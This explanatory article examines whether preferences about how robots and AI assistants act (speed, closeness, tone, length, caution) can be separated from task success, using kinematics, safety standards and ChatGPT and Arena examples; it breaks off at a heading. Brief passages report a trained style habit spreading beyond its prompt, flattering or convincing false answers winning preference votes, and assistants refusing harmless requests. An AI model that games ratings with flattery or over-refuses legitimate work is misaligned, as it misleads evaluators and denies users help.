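# Separating preferences about how a task is done from whether it succeeds

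## What manner and success are, and why people want to separate them

People who use a robot or an AI assistant care both whether it completes a task and how it does so. A robot bringing someone a cup can hurry or take its time, and come right up to the person's chair or stop a metre short. An assistant can answer a question about job interviews with encouragement or in a few curt sentences. The person gets the cup or the advice either way. Developers would like to adjust how such systems behave without changing how well they work, and researchers have begun to test how far this is possible.

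A *manner preference* is a wish about how a system carries out a task, including its speed, caution, distance from people, tone or length. *Task success* means that the result meets the stated goal, whatever the manner. For example, the cup arrives with the tea still in it, or the interview advice is sound. *Competence* is how reliably a system succeeds across the tasks its developers built it for, so a single success cannot establish it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a robot arm that estimates it can pour corn from a bowl into a pan in 8 attempts out of 10. On a similar task, pouring milk, the arm had succeeded in 3 attempts out of 5, and it had failed by knocking over the carton and being unable to pick it up again. Only the milk figure records actual performance, and five attempts are very few, but a useful statement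 of competence similarly gives the number of successes and attempts on a named task.

A *safety-relevant skill* is an ability whose loss can harm someone. The robot with the cup has to stop when a toddler crosses its path. The assistant has to correct a user who believes antibiotics cure flu, and refuse a user who wants help poisoning a neighbour. A *regression* is the loss of an ability that the system had before a change. Suppose the owner sets the robot to move faster and it then fails to stop for the toddler. The change has caused a regression in a skill more important than delivering cups, even if every cup still arrives full and on time.

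### Why one manner does not suit everyone

People often agree about the goal of a task but disagree about the manner. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that hands objects to people, where one user wants the item as quickly as possible and another prefers more cautious motion. They note that the goals of physical assistance are often objective, but that differences over how to reach them can significantly affect how efficiently a person and a robot work together.

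People can disagree widely about how close a robot should come. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk towards 41 seated people, one at a time, at 0.4 metres per second. Each person pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. With its arms down, the robot came to rest 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, depending on the room. With its arms straight out in front, the average was about 98 centimetres. Part of that increase is the length of the arms, since Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot. The averages are a poor guide for a designer, because to stay outside the comfort limit of four people in five, the robot would have had to stop 88 centimetres away with its arms down and 147 with them out. *CALM* treats physical safety as a fixed constraint, separate from these comfort distances, because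 a robot can bother someone without endangering them.

Findings on speed are less consistent. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* reports that Butler and Agah found approach speeds of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 metres per second the most comfortable and speeds above 1 metre per second uncomfortable. But Sardar and colleagues found that people trusted a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second more than one moving at 0.4. Preferences also vary with activity. Rossi and colleagues found that seated people preferred a robot to stop closer than walking people did. A single factory default would therefore not suit everyone in every situation.

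Users of assistants differ in much the same way. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (November 2025), Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of applications, reported from the company's user research that some people want extremely direct and neutral responses, while others want empathy and conversation. Most want both at different times, with more empathy when they discuss health or relationships and more directness when they search for something. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, had more than 800 million users by then.

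### How developers change a manner

Here, a *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, that determine which outputs a given input is likely to produce. Training adjusts the weights. After training stops, they stay fixed while people use the model.

The easiest way to change a model's manner is to change its *system prompt*, which doesn't require changing the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's messages, and the model processes them together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, which describes the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

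Other methods do change the weights. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer trains a finished model further on example responses so that its own responses come to resemble them. Training on warm examples, for instance, makes the model warmer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model instead produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored higher. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for the Nerdy personality, rewarding answers in the right playful style.

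An *adapter* is a small set of trainable numbers added to a model to change its behaviour without altering its original weights. A developer who dislikes the result can remove the adapter to restore the previous model.

Any of this training can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change. Testers therefore keep *held-out tasks*, which they leave out of the training. For example, a developer who trains an assistant to converse warmly can test it on held-out algebra problems to see how the training affected its algebra.

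Robots increasingly run on similar models. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 312 simulated household tasks, gave such models a picture of the whole scene, a picture from a camera on the robot's hand, and a line of text that stated the task and then the preference. The model produced the arm's next action, then repeated the process with new pictures. Because task and manner arrive in the same line of text and pass through the same weights, there is reason to doubt that they will stay separate on their own.

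### OpenAI's settings and its claim about them

ChatGPT users can choose a manner from a menu. OpenAI added the presets Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky with its GPT-5.1 update in November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The company's help page lists these five personalities plus Default and Cynical. OpenAI retired another, Nerdy, in March 2026. Finer controls followed on 19 December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji each to More, Default or Less.

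On its help page about personalities, OpenAI writes, "Changing your personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do", and adds that the safety rules stay the same. Simo wrote at the launch that the model has the same capabilities under the default and every preset. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* makes the same claim about the finer controls.

Some of the separation comes from keeping the chosen personality out of the work the user requests. OpenAI explains that a user who has selected the Friendly personality and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs should get plain, working code without the chattiness. An email draft or a résumé likewise follows the user's instructions and the context, not necessarily the chosen personality.

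In ordinary conversation, the same sentences carry both style and substance, and there OpenAI's own examples are less reassuring. OpenAI illustrates its warmth setting with two replies to a request for interview tips. The warmer reply recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, so the candidate who asked for warmth gets less advice. The samples on the personality page also differ in substance. When asked whether a raccoon could be taught to use a tennis racket, the Default sample begins "Technically… maybe" and the Candid sample answers "not really". These help-page illustrations show how easily content changes when someone sets out to change only the tone, though they prove nothing about the product itself.

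How much testing ChatGPT needs depends on whether the claim is true. Seven personalities and four settings with three positions each make 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴), before any custom instructions. If manner and competence are independent, OpenAI can test ChatGPT under one combination and rely on the result for the other 566. Otherwise, each combination is in effect a slightly different system, and someone has to check that it still does arithmetic correctly and still corrects the user about antibiotics. The help pages state the claim without test results.

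### Three claims of independence

People who call manner "independent" of success may mean that one can *describe* manner apart from success, that some system *could* vary its manner while its success held steady, or that the usual methods, the prompts and training runs above, achieve this *in practice*. OpenAI's statement is the third kind of claim, which is by far the strongest because it presupposes the other two and adds a claim about existing tools.

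How a task is done can mostly be described separately from whether it succeeds. Li and colleagues define a preference as a variable independent of the task goal that constrains how a robot reaches the goal without replacing it. For example, when a robot is told to put a mug on the table, one user wants it to avoid a certain part of the table and another wants the handle to face outward. In both cases, the mug ends up on the table. Li and colleagues score success and preference separately, and the scores can differ widely. The robot model π0.5, which had no training on preferences, completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a preference about motion but scored only 24% for satisfying the preference.

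Manner and success are harder to separate when a preference affects which object to use. A third user likes to protect table surfaces, so the robot should put the mug on a coaster. On preferences of this type, π0.5 completed only 19% of the tasks, and the success and preference scores were identical for each of the six models that Li and colleagues tried without preference training. Apparently, a robot that ignored the profile in these tests also failed the task, so the two scores measured the same thing. A similar problem arises in conversation. Simo remarks that someone who could edit a husband's traits might make him always agree. An assistant that always agrees will sometimes be wrong, so a preference for agreeableness can affect success as well as tone.

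For the claim about possibility, a simple case is nearly enough. A robot that carries a lidded cup along a fixed path can follow the same path at half the speed and still deliver the cup. The independence has limits (the person may need the cup within a minute), but within some range it plainly exists. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, build the separation into a robot's design. They distinguish tasks, which define what the robot should do, from styles, which specify how. They write the robot's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, as

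π(a | s, θ)

where *a* is the action, *s* is everything the robot senses at that moment, and θ is the style. The robot cannot observe θ, so a second network learns to reduce each demonstration to a style value, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstration given that value. When the robot is in use, a language model turns a request such as "more gently than before" into a new value somewhere between the two extremes in the demonstrations.

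This gives manner its own control, which the models in *LIBERO-PeRM* lack, but it does not guarantee that success stays constant as the control changes. Robledo and colleagues train the system to reproduce the demonstrated actions and to keep differences between style values proportional to differences between the movements. In their simulated wiping task, the style is the height of the arm, which determines the pressure on the table. Neither training objective measures whether the table ends up clean.

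Nearly all the evidence bears on the claim about practice, because an experiment tests a particular method on a particular system. The goblins in OpenAI's title are a mild case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for Nerdy style, which had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is that training had spread the habit, possibly helped along when the model's own outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The change was one of manner, and OpenAI reported no loss of ability, but the case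 counts against the assumption that a manner developers train under one setting will stay there.

In other cases, success itself declined. University of Oxford researchers trained language models to be warmer and found that they made more errors, and Anthropic withdrew a limit on the length of replies in its coding tool, Claude Code, after the quality of its coding suffered. In robotics, Li and colleagues trained an adapter for π0.5 on ordinary tasks and then on tasks with preferences, after which it completed only 52% of tasks without preferences. When they mixed both kinds of task in a single training run, it completed 91%. Both versions learned the preferences, so the preferences alone cannot explain the loss, and the order of training mattered a great deal. However, the mixed version succeeded on only 67% of tasks with motion preferences, compared with 90% for an adapter trained only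 on preference tasks. Ordinary tasks were also part of the training mixture, so the 91% does not measure success on held-out tasks or show what happened to abilities that neither kind of task exercised.

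## Deciding which parts of manner are free to vary

Before offering people a choice of manner, a developer has to work out how much choice there is. One way is to fix the goal and the safety rules, list the ways of doing the task, and see how many satisfy both. A robot could carry a cup of tea across a living room along thousands of paths and at many speeds. Some combinations would spill the tea, and some would take the robot past a toddler too fast for it to stop. The owner can choose any of the others.

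Manner is free to vary only among the ways of doing a task that both reach the goal and obey the safety rules. The safety rules are easy to forget because a dangerous run can look like a success. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, that unsafe behaviour can persist even when the robot nominally completes its task. For example, a robot may swing hot tea over a toddler's head and still deliver it, and a developer who checked only for delivery would count that path as an acceptable style.

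### Arms with joints to spare

Robot arms are an unusually clean case, because engineers can calculate part of this freedom. A person with one palm flat on a table can still raise and lower the elbow, and many robot arms can do something similar. *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level* (2022) defines a robot as redundant if it has more degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, than its task requires. Haviland and Corke (2022), in *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*, give the standard equation for using the surplus:

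q′ = J⁺x′ + (I − J⁺J)q₀′

Here q′ lists the joint speeds and x′ is the hand velocity the task requires. The matrix J converts joint speeds into hand velocity, so x′ = Jq′. Its pseudo-inverse J⁺ gives the smallest joint speeds that produce the required hand velocity. The vector q₀′ represents the preferred manner and can be any joint motion. Multiplying it by (I − J⁺J), where I is the identity matrix, removes the part that would move the hand and leaves what engineers call null-space motion.

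The simplest example is a hand on two sliding rails, one mounted on the other and both pointing the same way. The hand's speed is the sum of the two rail speeds, so J = [1 1]. Suppose the task needs a hand speed of x′ = 1. The pseudo-inverse is the column (½, ½), so without any preference each rail moves at ½. Now suppose the owner wants the lower rail to do the moving, which makes q₀′ = (1, 0). The matrix I − J⁺J has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and it turns (1, 0) into (½, −½). Adding the two parts gives

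q′ = (½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0)

The lower rail now moves at 1 and the upper rail at 0, so the hand still moves at 1 + 0 = 1. A preference for both rails to speed up, q₀′ = (1, 1), would have changed the hand's motion, so the same matrix maps it to (0, 0) and it has no effect. No choice of q₀′ can change the hand's motion, since J(I − J⁺J) = J − J = 0.

Yan, Chen and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Vision-Based Control of Redundant Robots*, used this freedom for a bystander's benefit. Their robot arm was holding its hand at a target point when someone stretched awkwardly over the arm to fetch tools. An operator wearing a mixed-reality headset dragged two sliders to change the arm's shape and make room. The hand stayed within 27 pixels of its target in a camera image 1,440 pixels wide, so the separation was close but not perfect on real hardware with an uncalibrated camera. The experiment did not measure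 the bystander's comfort.

If an arm has exactly as many joints as the task needs, J is a square matrix. Except in certain poses, J⁺ is then the ordinary inverse, so I − J⁺J is zero and every preference about the joints drops out of the equation. Haviland and Corke therefore exclude null-space methods for the UR5, a six-joint arm, when the task fixes all six numbers that describe the hand's position and orientation. They describe an alternative called slack, which they call "essentially intentional error". It gives the arm some choice of manner by letting the hand deviate slightly from its required motion.

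Yet the arm that made room for the bystander was also a UR5. It had freedom to spare because its task fixed only the hand's position, which takes three numbers, and left its orientation open. Redundancy therefore depends on the stated goal as well as the machine. *ODE Methods for Computing One-Dimensional Self-Motion Manifolds* (2025) points out that many tasks for six-joint arms involve only five degrees of freedom, and that specifying all six is "unnecessarily constraining". A drill, for instance, bores the same hole however the arm rotates it about its own axis. Developers of assistants make the same mistake if they define a correct answer as one that matches a reference text word for word, which leaves no room for tone to vary.

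The equation preserves only the hand's motion. In another test by Yan and colleagues, the hand traced a circle while someone put a toolbox beside the base of the arm, outside the camera's view. The operator steered a joint away from the box without disturbing the circle, but steering it into the box would have left the circle undisturbed too. Because the null space only describes freedom within G, someone still has to check S.

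### Speed and closeness

Two preferences that each seem free to vary can still restrict each other. Whenever a robot works near people, for example, its speed restricts how close it can come to them, because a faster robot needs more room to stop.

Industrial safety rules put a number on this. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, defines a protective separation distance, the closest that any dangerous moving part of a robot may come to a person. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 has absorbed the specification. The distance formulas are now in Annex L of its second part, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, write the rule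 as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's boundary before detection, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. With constant speeds and steady braking, the formula becomes

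S_p = v_h(T_r + v_r/a) + v_rT_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and a the deceleration.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the last three terms add up to 0.33 metres. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, the distance is 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 metres. At half that speed, it is 1.21 metres.

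| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Allowances | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 0.33 m | 1.90 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.72 m | 0.16 m | 0.33 m | 1.21 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.52 m | 0.07 m | 0.33 m | 0.92 m |

An owner who wants the robot both fast and close may therefore be asking for a combination outside the set, even if each wish would be fine alone. Yang and colleagues imagine a workstation with only 1.5 metres available, where a robot moving at 1 metre per second breaks the rule. Solving the formula for speed gives a limit of about 0.72 metres per second. Better brakes or quicker sensors would raise that limit, and a slower computer would lower it. At the original speed, every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, so a developer who installs a larger, slower model to interpret people's preferences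 may have to keep the robot further from them.

Comfort is a poor substitute for this calculation. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, seated people were comfortable, on average, with the robot less than 70 centimetres away when its arms were down. With Yang and colleagues' inputs, the formula gives a minimum distance of 1.09 metres at that robot's speed. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the person may walk towards the robot. If designers could rely on everyone staying seated, the same formula would give 45 centimetres.

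Hartmann and colleagues report that the first part of ISO 10218 excludes, among other things, household products and service robots for the public. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that personal-care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. A robot that carries tea at home may therefore be subject to different rules, but it still needs enough room to brake.

Factories often make a robot's speed depend on its distance from people. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner measures the distance d to the nearest person. The robot stops if d is below an inner boundary d₀ and runs at its normal speed if d is above an outer boundary d₁. In between, its speed is the normal speed multiplied by (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀). An operator who prefers a gentler robot can lower the normal speed without changing the boundaries.

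The limits also depend on how much information the system has about people's movements. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm that repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a recorded person. A standard safety module, which assumed that the person was always approaching at constant speed, slowed the arm to 15% of its planned pace on average and allowed 41 laps. A controller that used the person's measured acceleration ran at 81% of the planned pace and completed 789 laps, but it reached only 93% of the waypoints, while the standard module reached all of them. Much of the standard module's slowness came from its assumption about the person. The faster controller's safety still needs checking, though, because in tests on a real arm the robot sometimes kept moving towards the person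 for a moment when the two were already too close, as it couldn't reverse quickly enough.

### When caution makes a robot fail

A developer can't safely turn a robot's caution up to the maximum, because the robot would then never move and so never deliver the tea.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described a planner that fails this way in crowds. Above a certain level of complexity, it classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that this happens partly because the planner predicts a wide region where each pedestrian might go, and together these regions cover all the available space. Even perfect knowledge of each person's path would not be enough if the planner had no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, so a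 robot may have a way through only because someone will step aside, and a planner that ignores this finds no safe path even though one exists.

A planner that includes cooperation can be safer as well as quicker. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports that one such planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

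In more recent simulations, reported in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a cautious planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but it ran out of time in 7% of trials in sparse crowds and 59% in dense ones. Classical freezing happens when no collision-free path exists, whereas here the robot waited because the planner's scoring favoured paths that made little progress. The less cautious planner used for comparison succeeded in only 18% of the dense trials, and most of its failures were collisions. Of the two, most owners would choose the planner that makes them wait.

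In *TASC* (2026), by contrast, the extra caution caused collisions. The robot collided with a pedestrian in 17.4% of runs with ten simulated pedestrians. When the experimenters made it stop whenever a collision was less than 2 seconds away, the rate rose to 30.9%, because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. It also ran out of time in 14% of runs. *TASC* notes that the collision rate depends on how weakly its simulated pedestrians give way, and real ones would probably avoid a stopped robot more often. Still, a developer can't assume that the more cautious setting is safer. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) accordingly counts collisions and time spent nearly motionless as separate failures.

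An assistant has to refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. If it also refuses to help someone poison the rats in a cellar, it has failed at a legitimate task and protected nobody. An operator can reasonably choose how readily the assistant asks questions or adds caveats in cases between these two, but not whether it refuses the first request and helps with the second.

### When brevity removes a warning

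Suppose someone has told an assistant to be brief and asks what removes limescale and mould from a shower. "Descaler for the limescale, bleach for the mould" is short and correct. But many descalers are acids, and acid mixed with bleach gives off chlorine gas, so someone who uses both at once could be hurt. The answer needs another sentence telling the person never to combine them.

The question, rather than the user's taste, determines the minimum length of an answer. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs one word. A fixed word limit would therefore be too generous for some questions and dangerously short for others. A better approach is to decide what an adequate answer must contain, including any warning, and then shorten everything else to suit the user's preference.

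### A driving profile and the speed limit

Tesla lets its customers choose a manner of driving that can conflict with the law. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, has profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry. In October 2025 the company added Mad Max, which its update notes describe as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Drivers can also set the percentage by which the car may exceed the speed limit.

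On 24 October the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, said it was seeking information from Tesla about the new profile. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) mentions drivers' social media reports that cars using the profile could exceed posted limits, but these are not an official finding. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes (Claims Journal, 2025). That investigation concerns the system as a whole.

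A menu of settings can serve both a driver in a hurry and one who wants a quiet ride, as long as the car stays within the speed limit. Settings that take the car above the limit let the driver break the law. The regulator's statement makes no exception for keeping up with speeding traffic, which a defender of the percentage setting might say is sometimes necessary. Under the statement, the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying all traffic safety laws, even though the software controls the car's speed. So drivers can't tell from the menu alone which settings are lawful on a given road.

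### Sorting a wish

These cases suggest a procedure for deciding whether a wish is a free preference, a preference within limits, or a requirement:

1. State the goal as loosely as the task allows. List the safety rules and laws separately, in a form that someone can test. Yang and colleagues give the example "the robot shall yield to pedestrians", which they don't count as testable until someone restates it as a measurable condition on separation distance.
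2. Vary one wish from one extreme to the other while holding everything else constant. If the goal and the rules hold throughout, the wish is a free preference. If they hold over part of the range, it is a preference within limits, and the developer records where the limits are. If the goal or a rule dictates the answer, it is a requirement, and no setting should be able to change it.
3. Vary wishes together, starting with pairs that plausibly interact, such as speed and distance. If the limit on one moves with the other, record a formula or a table instead of a single number.
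4. Sort again when the situation changes, for example when a person enters the room, the user asks a different question, or the developer changes the brakes or the model.

Much of this can be calculated for the robot's speed and distance. An assistant's caution and brevity have no equation like the one for the rails, so the developer has to try the settings on many requests and will miss any limit that none of those requests reaches.

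Most wishes divide into parts that belong in different classes:

| Wish | Free preference | Preference within limits | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Any pace in an empty room that keeps the tea in the cup and arrives in time | Near people, any pace below the maximum for the current distance | Stopping for the toddler; obeying a speed limit |
| Distance | Which side of an empty room the robot uses | Any distance beyond the protective one for the current speed | Keeping the protective distance while moving |
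| Caution | Whether the robot pauses in an empty doorway | How early it slows for people, provided that it still arrives | Avoiding collisions; refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |
| Length | How much small talk surrounds a complete answer | How far to shorten the explanation | Keeping the necessary facts and warnings |

The distance row needs the words "while moving" because the robot can't hand someone a cup from 1.90 metres away. It has to stop and let the person reach for the cup, or finish the approach under a different rule that limits the force of any contact.

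The same request can also be a preference in one task and a requirement in another. Someone who asks for a short message is usually stating a preference, and a few extra words do no harm. But if the message has to fit into a 160-character text, its length is part of the goal, and a 170-character draft fails. If a necessary warning won't fit within the limit, the assistant should explain the conflict instead of dropping the warning.

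## Measuring manner and success separately

Suppose a developer shows 100 people one answer from an assistant's old version and one from a new, warmer version, and 60 prefer the warmer answer. The warmer answer may have been more accurate, people may have liked its tone, or they may have liked the tone enough to overlook mistakes. The figure of 60 fits all three explanations, and in the third case the developer should not release the new version. The same problem arises with robots. If someone prefers a slow run that delivered a full cup of tea to a fast one that spilled half of it, the choice may have nothing to do with speed.

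The confusion gets worse when developers train on such choices. They usually fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two attempts people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. If most of the slow runs in the data also succeeded, a reward model can predict the choices from slowness, success or any mix of the two, and training may then favour slow runs that fail.

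### Scoring success first

The simplest remedy is to measure success without human judgment, so that the result doesn't depend on how pleasant the attempt was. A developer can weigh the tea left in the cup, compare an algebra answer with the known solution, or run a program against tests.

Such rules need checking too. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, scores how reliably they use a command line during real work. Its original rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden by chained commands. Arena replaced the rules in October 2026 with a language model that examines each command's purpose and outcome, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

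Once success has its own score, the developer can score manner only on successful attempts. A robot that drops the cup after two seconds hasn't made a quick delivery. Likewise, a measure of how high the robot carries the cup should include only successful deliveries.

This can still mislead, because two systems may succeed at different tasks. Suppose two robots that move at the same pace each attempt ten easy deliveries, which take 10 seconds each, and ten hard ones, which take 30. One completes all twenty, averaging 20 seconds. The other fails every hard delivery, so its average is 10 seconds and it looks twice as fast. The developer should compare times on the deliveries that both robots completed and report the success rates, 100% and 50%, alongside. Arena had a related problem with its score for responding to corrections, which covered only the turns after a user had corrected the model.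 A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Since 30 September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.

### Comparing attempts that both succeed

Developers can also ask people to compare only successful runs. If both runs reach the goal without hitting anything, people can choose between them only by manner. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs of robot navigation runs to test whether people's preferences depend on whether they watch the robot in VR or in 2D.

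The researchers trained four controllers to drive a simulated wheeled robot across a space containing boxes and one motionless person, and encouraged each controller to move differently. They discarded runs with collisions or looping paths, then paired runs that had the same start and goal. Thirty-one people judged 25 pairs each under three conditions, making 2,325 choices in total: in virtual reality, on a flat screen from the simulated person's position, and on a flat screen from above.

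On average, a participant's choices in any two formats agreed for only 67 to 69% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, which cannot be measured here because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same format. A person who gave their settled answer 81% of the time in every format would agree with themselves about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69). But the disagreements leaned in one direction, with people using flat screens favouring shorter, straighter runs that sometimes passed closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance because they had not controlled how the two runs in a pair differed.

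They then trained one reward model and one robot controller on the choices from each format. The learned preference had a weight of 20% in the training score, and the original navigation reward, which covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, had 80%. Some such term is necessary with matched pairs, because choices between two successful runs contain no information about how to succeed. The researchers tested each controller on 1,000 simulated runs:

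| Source of preferences | Average closest distance to the person | Average speed | Travel time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 0.51 m/s | 9.6 s | 94.2% |
| Flat screen, from above | 1.20 m | 0.50 m/s | 9.7 s | 94.1% |
| Flat screen, from the person's position | 1.28 m | 0.49 m/s | 11.0 s | 94.9% |
| None | 1.25 m | 0.51 m/s | 9.8 s | 94.8% |

The same people judged the same pairs in virtual reality and in a view from above. The robot trained on their virtual-reality choices kept 13 centimetres further from the person than the robot trained on the choices they made from above, at nearly the same speed. The robot trained on the choices made from above came closer to the person than the robot trained without preferences. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance, and some of the 13 centimetres may be too, since de Heuvel and colleagues report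 no repeat training runs.

It is harder to know which format gave the right answer. Participants were more confident in their virtual-reality choices, and 81% ranked virtual reality the most useful format. It also shows the distance roughly as a bystander would experience it. But the flat video from the person's position has the same viewpoint, and it produced the longest detours, with an average path of 5.4 metres against 4.9 for the other formats. To find out which is right, someone would have to ask people standing near a physical robot. Until then, a developer should at least avoid mixing choices from different formats in one training set.

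### Correcting for style afterwards

Arena can't match its comparisons in this way. Its visitors type their own questions and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The answers may differ in accuracy, length and layout all at once, so Arena corrects for style after the vote.

Its rankings start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB)

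Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first published in August 2024, added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·Δstyle)

Δstyle is how much more of some visible feature A's answer has than B's, and γ is how strongly that feature affects votes. A computer finds the strengths and γ together by choosing the values that best predict all the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang used four features, each with its own γ: length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra words matter more to a short answer. Answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520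 words differ by 0.02.

Length had the largest effect by far. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

A worked example shows the size of the adjustment. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons against a rival, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer, so that Δstyle = 1. Suppose also that γ = 0.3. The steps are:

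1. Convert the win rate to the scale of the strengths: ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405.
2. Subtract the part due to length: 0.405 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.105.
3. Convert back: σ(0.105) ≈ 0.526.

The adjusted rate, called a *length-controlled win rate*, estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. It is about 53%, so most of the model's lead came from writing longer answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of assistants, has a length-controlled version based on a similar idea.

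Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A value of γ estimated on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another. In May 2026 Arena added similar terms for two biases unrelated to style, found in votes from a new kind of comparison. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI, a data company, also applies style control in its own ranking, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

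### When the correction misleads

The correction depends on variation in length. Suppose every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, s. The expression inside σ would then be

βA − βB + γ(sA − sB) = (βA + γsA) − (βB + γsB)

and the votes would determine only the two sums in brackets. Nobody could work out how much of each sum was strength and how much was length. In practice γ can be estimated because the same model writes more on some occasions than on others. Unfortunately, it often writes more because it has more to say.

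In the question about cleaning a shower, one answer recommends descaler and bleach, and a longer one adds that the two must never be mixed. People who vote for the longer answer because of the warning are rewarding content, but if this happens often, the formula attributes their votes to length. In the worked example, if all the extra length had been necessary warnings, 60% would have been the fair figure, and the adjustment to 53% would have penalised the model for giving complete answers.

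Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, and they planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself. A developer can run a small trial by preparing two versions of each answer with the same facts and warnings, padding one of them, and asking people to choose. Any preference for the longer version then comes from the padding.

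The formula can also correct too little, because any style feature it leaves out still counts towards a model's strength. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive, with the caveat that a positive tone might go along with better answers. Flattery or unjustified confidence could still win votes. Even with a perfect correction for style, the scores would still reflect what people prefer, and a false answer that convinced them would score well, so answers also need to be checked for correctness.

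### When users disagree

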